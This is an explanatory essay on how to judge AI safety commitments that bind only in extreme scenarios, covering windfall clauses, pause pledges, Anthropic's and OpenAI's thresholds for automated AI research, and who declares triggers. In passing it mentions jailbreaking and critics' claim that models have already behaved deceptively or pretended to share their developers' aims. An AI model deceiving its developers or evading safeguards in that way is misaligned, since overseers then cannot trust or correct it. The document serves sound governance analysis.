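# How to evaluate AI safety commitments that bind only in extreme scenarios

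## What these commitments are and why they are hard to judge

An extreme-scenario commitment is a promise whose main burden arises only if a rare, high-stakes condition, called the trigger, occurs. Several AI companies have made such promises. Some are promises to give away profits above an enormous level or to limit what investors can earn. Others are promises to hold back a model, or stop developing it, if it proves able to help someone cause mass deaths. Until the trigger occurs, a company can honour its promise while doing very little, so outsiders have almost no events from which to judge what the promise is worth.

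The windfall clause is the purest example. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI firms bind themselves to donate a meaningful share of their profits if those profits became historically unprecedented, and suggested 1% of the world's total economic output as an indicative threshold. They thought such profits unlikely but not implausible. A return cap instead limits investors' returns to a set multiple of what they invested. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted one in 2019, and it too would cost nobody anything until returns grew very large.

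A pause at a capability threshold has a different trigger, a level of dangerous ability in an AI model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described this pledge as perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP.

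A commitment to pause is the most severe kind of if-then commitment. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay if they are not. Safeguards are measures that limit a model's misuse, theft or harmful behaviour. Many if-then commitments require milder steps than a pause, such as tighter security or restrictions on who may use the model. Companies usually collect these commitments in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on severe risks from their most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with such a framework, more than double the number a year earlier.

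A company can have a framework without having made an extreme-scenario commitment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, regularly updates its comparison of the published policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Of the twelve policies in the December 2025 version, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight had conditions for halting its development. Only seven had both a capability threshold and a condition for halting development.

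### A model commitment in six parts

The clearest example comes from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the first policies of this kind and later joined Anthropic. Karnofsky wrote the example himself because he wanted one free of the commercial and legal aims that shape a corporate document. It concerns an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to build such a weapon, and even fewer both know how and want to build one. A capable enough model, if freely available, would give an adviser to everyone who wants to build such a weapon.

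A commitment like this has six parts to check: what triggers it, what action it promises, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, what the escape clause allows, who can amend the promise, and what follows a breach.

The trigger in Karnofsky's version is a model that can interactively advise a malicious person to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes describe a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant experience, and give more than 10% as an example of a substantial chance. He left "catastrophically damaging" open but offered the Covid-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference. Even so, his wording is much more precise than what companies had published by then. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire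 Capabilities for AI*, quoted thresholds from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that they left a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI's, for example, depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance".

The promised action has two parts. A developer may deploy a model with this capability only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Each protection is useless without the other, because users can often talk a model into ignoring its training to refuse dangerous requests (jailbreaking), and anyone who holds the weights can remove that training altogether. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky took this to mean that the developer would very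 probably have to pause further development once warning signs appear.

Keeping the promise becomes expensive at that point, by design. In his later piece, Karnofsky reserved if-then commitments for risks whose safeguards are expensive or take a long time to prepare. If a quick, cheap measure is enough, a company can take it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, so it doesn't need a conditional promise.

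The model commitment contains nothing about who decides. Karnofsky separately noted that two companies planned to share test results with their boards and commission outside audits. Published frameworks are not much clearer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. For significant actions such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and the researchers could not tell who had the final decision or a veto.

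An escape clause releases a company from its commitment in stated circumstances. Karnofsky suggested a short one for early voluntary commitments, which would let a company stop adhering if a rival that does not adhere is close to building more capable models. The version in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) is much more demanding. A company must first believe that the risk from other developers' continued scaling is unacceptably high, and must have exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. If it then continues scaling, it must tell its employees, board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe.

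A company at the front of a competitive industry nearly always has a rival close behind, so the short wording could release it from its commitment at almost any time, without any announcement. Karnofsky hoped in 2024 that the situation was not imminent, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in if-then commitments. Under METR's wording, a company that abandons its commitment must at least admit the danger to people who might act on the admission.

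Karnofsky's text also does not settle who has the power to amend a commitment, but all twelve published policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. Anthropic's rule, as quoted in the online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, was that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. Because the rule required only consultation, the executives could propose deleting a pledge to pause, and the board could approve the deletion, without the trust's agreement.

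Breaking a voluntary promise normally carries no penalty beyond embarrassment. Karnofsky treated enforcement separately from design, and expected the long-run success of if-then commitments to depend on qualified outside auditors and on regulation. California has since partly provided that regulation through Senate Bill 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

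In 2023, METR divided the subject differently, into limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Limits and evaluation correspond roughly to the trigger, and protections and response to the promised action. Accountability covers nearly everything else. The six-part division splits accountability into separate parts because a promise can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, a precise trigger is of little use if a company can change the threshold the same week it reaches it.

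### Why a clean record is weak evidence

The natural way to judge someone's promises is by their record of keeping them. This works well enough for a promise to publish a safety report with every new model, because the promise falls due several times a year and a company that does not mean it will soon fail to publish a report.

Now take a trigger that has a 5% chance of occurring in any given year, and a company that would certainly break its promise if it did. In one year, the company shows no breach with probability 0.95. Over three years, if the years are independent, it shows none with probability

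0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95³ ≈ 0.857,

or about 86%. A company that would certainly keep its promise shows no breach with probability 1. Three clean years therefore favour "would keep it" over "would break it" by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.857, which is about 1.17. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely should move from 50% to 54%.

How much a clean record is worth depends almost entirely on how often the trigger comes round:

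| Chance of the trigger each year | Chance that a certain promise-breaker looks clean after 3 years | Factor favouring "would keep it" after 3 years | Same factor after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 5% | 86% | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| 20% | 51% | 1.95 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8 | 1,024 |

At 5% a year, an observer would need about 45 clean years to reach a factor of ten. No AI company is that old.

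Even 1.17 is a high estimate, because it assumes that outsiders would notice every breach. If they would notice only half, the factor after three years drops to about 1.08. They would probably miss some, because the company usually runs the tests and interprets the results, and it also bears the consequences if a threshold has been reached. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, relays Anthropic's own statement that it had an incentive not to declare the higher thresholds reached, because reaching them would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. Vague wording also makes breaches harder to detect. Stelling and colleagues concluded that for many current commitments, it is difficult to determine whether the company has kept them.

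But if everyone can see that the trigger has not occurred, the factor is exactly 1. A company that would keep its promise and one that would break it have behaved identically, so the observer has learned nothing about which kind this company is. The small amount of evidence in the 5% example comes entirely from the possibility that the trigger occurred unnoticed and the company kept its promise.

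The constant 5% is also a simplification. Models grow more capable from year to year, so a threshold that was out of reach may be close eighteen months later. Early years without a breach therefore provide almost no information, and the useful evidence is how the company behaves as the threshold approaches. For example, a company that weakens or withdraws a commitment shortly before the trigger never breaches it, so counting breaches would make its record look perfect. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already made their commitments weaker or less specific in revisions, without clear justification.

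Like the record, a company's signature is weak evidence that it will follow through. These promises are easy to obtain in large part because the trigger is improbable. O'Keefe and colleagues based their case that directors may lawfully adopt a windfall clause partly on its low expected cost. METR and Karnofsky both counted broad appeal as an advantage of if-then commitments. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities soon can support such a commitment because it will bring important safeguards, and someone who expects them late or never can support it because, as Karnofsky put it, it may "amount to little beyond running evaluations". This broad appeal helps build a coalition, but it also means that a company that thinks the trigger is remote gives up very little by signing, whether or not it intends to follow through.

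A commitment is credible if the company would probably keep it after the trigger is reached. An evaluator can't establish this from the signature or from years in which the trigger isn't reached, because some promises are worth making now but not worth keeping later, which economists call time inconsistency. The evaluator has to predict what the company would do from the terms of the promise and the position the company would be in: what it would lose by keeping the promise, what it would gain by backing out then, and who could stop it from backing out.

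### Four effects of a commitment

People hope these commitments will restrain the company at the trigger, but a commitment can also inform outsiders, serve as a model for law, and force the company to prepare beforehand. The people who designed the early policies put a good deal of weight on these other effects. METR stated in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient to contain the risks from AI, and Karnofsky warned against expecting them to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities". Anthropic, however, had singled out the pledge to pause as the most notable thing in its policy, so readers who took restraint to be the main purpose were following the company's own emphasis.

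A commitment can prompt preparation by acting as a forcing function, a public goal that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. If a company expects its models to reach a dangerous capability in two years, and has said it will not release such a model without strong protection against jailbreaks, it has a reason to hire and fund people to build that protection now. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, reported that the policy had worked this way. It said it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks, and had activated the full set of safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. This is a company's account of its own success, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the policy. But preparation happens before the commitment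 is triggered, so outsiders can test the classifiers in advance by attacking them.

The effect on what outsiders know has been more mixed. A company that sets a threshold has to test for it, and if it publishes the results, governments and competitors learn how close its models are to being dangerous. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce wider agreement about the risks, but conceded that this mostly did not happen. Its models came close to some thresholds without clearly passing them. They did well enough on quick biology tests that the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. Stelling and colleagues looked across the industry and judged that current frameworks may be better understood as tools for companies' internal work on risk than as a way for outsiders to hold companies accountable.

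Commitments that demand more restraint can also produce less reliable information. The more a company must give up when it reports that a threshold has been reached, the stronger its reason to find that it hasn't been. A pledge to pause may therefore bias the test results that outsiders want, unless someone other than the company decides whether the threshold has been reached.

The policies have a better record of influencing law. METR had described them as a way for companies to try out tests and thresholds so that regulators could later adopt what worked. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules under which developers of the most capable models must produce frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped inform them. But lawmakers borrowed selectively. The California provisions that METR quotes require a large developer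 to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe how it sets its thresholds. They let the developer choose those thresholds, and the state itself does not prescribe a pause.

A commitment can thus be worth making even if the company breaks it when the trigger is reached. It is symbolic only if it changes what people say about the company and not what the company does. A promise that led the company to build real safeguards two years early is not symbolic, even if the company later abandons it. It is just as easy to trust a commitment too much, because good classifiers are evidence that a company prepares but not much evidence that it would stop if the trigger were reached.

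It is harder to say whether companies would keep preparing without the threat of restraint. One view is that a deadline has force because missing it would block a launch. Anthropic described its original policy as making safeguards a requirement for launching and training new models. The other view is that a published goal is enough if the company's leaders support it, because they won't want to explain in public why they missed it. Anthropic's policy now relies on the second view. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic wrote of its more ambitious, industry-wide safety measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it replaced hard requirements with public goals on which it will grade its own progress.

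## Checking whether the trigger can be measured and who decides

An evaluator starts with the trigger, because a promise never takes effect if nobody officially declares that its trigger has occurred. The evaluator checks, in order, whether anyone can observe the trigger, whether it occurs early enough for the promised action to help, who declares that it has occurred, and what the declarer loses by doing so. If nobody can measure the trigger, the decision rests on somebody's judgement, and the last two checks matter much more.

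A windfall clause has a measurable trigger, since a company's audited accounts show whether its profits have passed 1% of world output. Dangerous abilities in AI models are harder to observe, and the ability to automate AI research is among the hardest. This ability matters because it could speed up AI progress so much that other dangerous abilities arrive before their safeguards are ready. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for it. Anthropic introduced its threshold in October 2024 and had rewritten it four times by July 2026.

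### Anthropic's changing threshold

The 2024 threshold concerned AI systems that could significantly advance AI development. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the same revision replaced tests chosen in advance with an overall case, made by the company, that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are sensible reasons, but outsiders can check a score against a preset number much more easily than they can check an overall case.

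In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to describe the most pressing risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own, and explain how it had reduced them.

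The lower threshold soon became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, because it had already promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Taking the promised step even so is a good way to handle a trigger that nobody can measure well, although it is easiest when the step is only a written report.

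In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the outside reviewer METR also thought that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that models up to Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR did agree with the conclusion in light of later evidence.

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, version 3.0 of the policy removed the lower threshold. The only remaining threshold was AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. A model that automated entry-level research without doubling overall progress would have triggered a requirement under the old text but would not under the new one, so the first threshold is now reached later. Anthropic's general reason for the rewrite was that the danger depends on several developers, not one. That may justify looser obligations, but it doesn't explain why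 the company removed the lower threshold. Anthropic did start publishing regular risk reports whether or not a model had crossed a threshold, and its current policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

Readers then noticed that "two years in one" could mean two things: capabilities improving twice as fast, or researchers becoming twice as productive. In April 2026, version 3.1 specified the pace of capabilities. Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but the two readings are far apart, as an example in the current policy helps to show. Suppose that in a normal year, a company trains with 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. A year at double pace has to deliver that gain twice over:

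9 × 9 = 81.

If computing power still grows 3-fold, algorithms must improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

Tripling algorithmic progress takes far more than tripling researchers' productivity, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple economic model in which labour and experimental computing power matter equally. With that computing power fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour, so three times the progress needs 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra's own range was 4 to 9 times. She then raised the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and stressed that the figure was very uncertain. On these assumptions, a trigger based on productivity would fire when AI had doubled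 researchers' effective labour, while Anthropic's trigger fires only when AI has multiplied it by somewhere between four and ten.

In July 2026, Anthropic settled a different ambiguity in version 3.4. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI's help, and AI keeps it at the usual pace, then AI has doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but without any visible acceleration. Anthropic decided that this case would not count. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the making of still better AI, whereas in this case the trend might continue at the same speed. This choice also makes the trigger fire later than it would under the other interpretation. It is more practical, because a company can measure how fast its models improve but can only estimate how fast they would have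 improved without AI.

The current policy gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" progress at twice both the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI and the rate it would expect without that help. For the second, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

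All three rewrites in 2026 either delayed the trigger or chose the later of two readings. The word "expect" instead allows an earlier trigger, because the company can declare the threshold crossed before the acceleration shows up in finished models. Anthropic has reason to want this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. In October 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred.

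### A threshold inside the margin of error

A difficult case for version 3.4 arose almost immediately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described exceeding 2 as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by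 then.

No method of measuring AI progress can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR also published a broader assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

With a range that wide, whether a company must act depends on who has to prove what, so a commitment that doesn't assign the burden of proof leaves much of the trigger undefined. If the company must act unless it can show that the acceleration is below 2, it must act here, because the true figure could be 3. If it must act only once someone shows that the acceleration is above 2, it can carry on, because the true figure could be 1.3.

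Better tests would narrow the range, but models can improve beyond what those tests can measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic saying it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments. Its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' abilities.

Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, calls this kind of situation a grey zone, where a company can no longer make a good case that a risk is low but can't make a compelling case that it is high. His example is help with biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic's quick tests had been inconclusive. The company strengthened its protections in May 2025, and more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its efforts included a well-resourced randomised controlled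 trial, which assigns participants to groups by chance. In February 2026, Karnofsky described the trial's results as forthcoming.

The designers of the early policies had hoped for a single line where a company could stop early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks this was a mistake, and he expects companies to spend a long time in a grey zone where danger is possible but unproven. He concludes that a company that stopped alone there would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. But a long grey zone can also be a reason to stop early, because a commitment that waits for proof offers no protection during that period. A commitment that takes effect at the start of the grey zone offers more protection, but it will sometimes stop a model that would have done no harm.

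Some critics argue that companies have already passed several reasonable triggers without stopping. An if-then commitment written in 2020, they suggest, might plausibly have called for a pause when a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this. The critics propose that companies honour such "retroactive" commitments now, by pausing until safety researchers agree on suitable safeguards and the companies put them in place. They think a company should act when a system looks potentially dangerous, and are not much concerned with whether it technically meets the trigger.

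One objection is that nobody made these promises, and that people writing them today already know what happened. Companies can also learn that they set a trigger badly. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards if a model could replicate and adapt without human help. In October 2024, the company turned this trigger into a checkpoint for further testing because it no longer believed the abilities it had originally specified warranted the stricter safeguards.

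A company trying to escape its promise could give the same explanation, so an evaluator should look at when the change was made and which way it moved the trigger. A change made while models are still far from the threshold deserves more trust than one made when they are close. Anthropic removed its lower threshold two weeks after saying it was struggling to rule out a crossing, which looks bad by this standard. In the company's favour, Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the wider rewrite for about a year, so the Opus 4.6 determination can't have started it.

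### OpenAI's threshold at five times the 2024 pace

OpenAI set its most serious threshold for automated research much higher. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level, which triggers tighter security, when its effect compared with 2024 is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level triggers a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level.

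Either of two indicators is enough to reach Critical. The leading indicator, meant to give early warning, is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator, based on results already achieved, is a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace must last for "several months". OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the shortened time.

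In 2026, critics objected that this trigger fires too late, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose that the pace jumps straight from normal to five times normal and then stays there. While OpenAI waits to see whether the faster pace lasts, models keep improving:

| Meaning of "several months" | Progress during the wait, at the 2024 pace | Complete generations, at four weeks each |
|---|---|---|
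| 3 months | 15 months | 3 |
| 6 months | 30 months | 6 |
| 9 months | 45 months | 9 |

A sudden jump is unrealistic, and a gradual rise makes the delay longer. Suppose the pace of progress climbs steadily from its 2024 level to five times that level over one year, then holds for six months. During the climb it averages three times the 2024 pace, which gives three years' worth of progress. The six months at full speed add another two and a half. The lagging indicator fires after 18 months, when models have made five and a half years' worth of progress. The pace doubles after only three months, when models have made four and a half months' worth of progress. Anthropic would need some time to detect a doubling too, but it would have a much better chance of acting before most of the change had happened.

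The framework partly addresses this objection. Either indicator is enough to reach Critical, so the leading one might be met first. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a system seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally determining that it has, and it intends the High level to prompt the security and safety investments that Critical would require. These provisions make it less likely that the company would reach Critical unprepared. But they don't make the halt come much earlier, because the High level does not require one and the framework contains no test for a "superhuman" research scientist. An agent that outperforms the best human researchers would presumably have been speeding up research for some time already. OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, so the threshold could change before it ever applied.

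The lagging indicator is also hard to measure. OpenAI defines a generation only by example, and successive models improve in different ways. The critics' alternative uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They would halt development when the horizon reached two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading conference, and would have an independent body decide when that had happened. They admit that two months is somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could try to measure the horizon, and OpenAI could not reinterpret the threshold as models approached it. The main weakness, which Anthropic also met with its own tests, is that the measurement is useful only if someone can build tasks long and hard enough to keep up with the models.

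### Who declares it, and at what cost

Both companies decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. OpenAI uses both test scores and what it calls "holistic judgment" to determine whether a threshold has been reached. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, its safety documentation listed outside evaluators for biological and cyber capabilities but none for self-improvement.

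At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The assessment needs their approval only when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose.

Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an external review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that it did not request one for the August report. Otherwise, Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if it has concluded that a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information. The rule therefore does not require a review when the company says that no model has crossed the threshold but others suspect that one has, which is when an outside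 opinion would be most useful.

METR reviewed the August report anyway, with extensive access to private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore know METR's verdict and that the redactions matter, but they can't check the reasoning. METR's finding that a crossing was plausible also did not oblige Anthropic to declare one.

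The remaining check is what a declaration would require the company to do. Declaring the upper threshold crossed could have forced Anthropic to pause under the 2025 policy. Under version 3, it mainly commits the company to more work, including ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, and systematic checks on how its models behave.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold crossed. Zinner reports that the company wrote in its amended prospectus that it had based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, Anthropic had released a document with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers expected acceleration. But a trigger based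 on expectations is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and its forecasts were among the material METR could not publish.

This sequence fits the theory that a company declares a threshold more readily when the consequences for it are lighter. But it is only one case, and Anthropic's models had improved a great deal since February, so the company might have made the same declaration under the old policy. The prospectus may also have mattered, because a company selling shares to the public can be liable for leaving out a material risk. That gave Anthropic a legal reason to disclose something its own policy left to its judgement.

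A company can also benefit from declaring that a trigger has been met, which creates a risk that it will do so too early. OpenAI's early agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Declaring AGI would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology from Microsoft, so Microsoft had good reason not to leave the decision to OpenAI.

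In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also reduced the consequences of a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI, although its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end at that point. In April 2026, they amended the agreement again, and the revenue payments now run through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.

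Microsoft first obtained an outside verifier, then tied the payments to a date instead of a disputed event. It could negotiate these changes because it was a party to the contract and had a lot of money at stake. The public, which a capability threshold is supposed to protect, has no contract with the AI developer and no comparable way to insist on an independent decision.

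## Working out what the windfall clause would cost a company

After examining the trigger, an evaluator estimates what keeping the promise would cost. For a pledge to pause, this means guessing how many sales the company would lose and how far rivals would get in the meantime. The cost of a windfall clause is much easier to estimate, because O'Keefe and colleagues included an illustrative formula in their proposal. They offered it as a proof of concept, not a final design, but it is specific enough to show how much a hugely successful company would pay and how little most companies would give up by signing.

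### The bill at each level of profit

The formula works like a progressive income tax. A company compares its annual pre-tax profits with gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. Each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket, so a company always keeps more by earning more. If the total bill jumped at some threshold, the company would have a reason to hold its reported profits just below that threshold.

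Take world product to be $120 trillion a year, a round figure close to recent estimates. The 1% rate then starts at profits of $120 billion, the 20% rate at $1.2 trillion and the 50% rate at $12 trillion. A company that earns $1.5 trillion owes

1% × ($1,200 billion − $120 billion) + 20% × ($1,500 billion − $1,200 billion) = $10.8 billion + $60 billion = $70.8 billion.

The same method gives the other totals:

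| Annual profits | Share of world product | Owed at 1% | Owed at 20% | Total owed | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 0.125% | $0.3 billion | none | $0.3 billion | 0.2% |
| $1.5 trillion | 1.25% | $10.8 billion | $60 billion | $70.8 billion | 4.7% |
| $6 trillion | 5% | $10.8 billion | $960 billion | $970.8 billion | 16.2% |

The 1% rate is about what a typical large US company already gives to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues included it so that a company would get used to paying while the sums were small and would find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

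When *The Windfall Clause* was written, Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above 0.1% of world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06%. Technology companies have since passed the 0.1% threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $132 billion in 2025 even after tax, and Apple earned about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year. Under the formula, Apple would have owed 1% of the $13 billion above the threshold, or $130 million. The 20% bracket starts at about nine times Apple's profits, and *The Windfall Clause* found no company in history that had reached it.

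Because the brackets depend on world product, they rise if AI makes the whole economy larger. If world product doubled to $240 trillion, a company earning $1.5 trillion would drop back into the 1% bracket and owe $12.6 billion instead of $70.8 billion. The clause is meant to work this way, because it targets profits that are large relative to the economy. This is harder to defend if the main purpose is to compensate people who lose their jobs, since just as many people could lose their jobs in a larger economy.

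The money would go to a separate body, the distributor, which would be the other party to the contract. "The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good" outlines three versions of this body. The first is a fund whose expert managers would pay for the most cost-effective projects to improve human welfare. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would finance teams that apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. The paper does not choose between them and predicts that the choice would take up much of the negotiation.

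### The expected cost of signing

A company deciding whether to sign will care more about the expected present cost than about these bills. That cost is the sum it would owe, multiplied by the chance of owing it and discounted because the payments are in the future. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year forever. With a 10% discount rate, they put the expected present cost at $649 million, about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor, gave in 2015.

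Their figure is somewhat too low because they multiplied each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay. A 10% discount rate normally means dividing by 1.1 instead, which gives about $1.08 billion. This is still a small sum for a company that could make trillions, so their argument still holds.

The assumed 41-year wait matters much more. Suppose instead that a company signs now and, if it succeeds, earns $1.5 trillion a year from the tenth year onwards. It would then owe $70.8 billion a year forever. With a 1% chance of success and a 10% discount rate, the expected present cost is

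0.01 × $70.8 billion ÷ (0.1 × 1.1⁹) ≈ $3.0 billion.

With a 41-year wait, the same promise would cost only about $0.16 billion. The probability and the discount rate also make a large difference:

| Chance of the windfall | Cost at a 5% discount rate | Cost at 10% | Cost at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9.1 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 5% | $45.6 billion | $15.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
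| 20% | $182.6 billion | $60.1 billion | $26.8 billion |

*Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026. $3.0 billion is 0.3% of that value, and $60.1 billion is 6%.

O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that signing would send "a convincing, costly signal" of a company's ethical intentions. But at a 1% chance of a windfall, signing has a low expected cost, so the signal is weak, as is usual for promises with a remote trigger. They also pointed out that directors who look after their shareholders should be less willing to sign as a windfall becomes more likely. If so, a signature is mild evidence that the company does not expect one. A signature from a company in the bottom row of the table would be stronger evidence of ethical intentions, because that company has a lot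 to lose.

### Why US law would probably allow it, and why early

The low expected cost is also central to the legal case. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts usually defer to directors' business decisions but expect corporate gifts to be reasonable. To judge this, the courts look at the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, which is 10% of annual taxable income. A company with profits of $6 trillion would owe about 16% of them under the clause.

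O'Keefe and colleagues replied that a court should judge the decision by what directors could expect when they signed. They compared the clause to stock options. In 2005, when investors valued Facebook at $100 million, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would be absurd pay for running a company of that size, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

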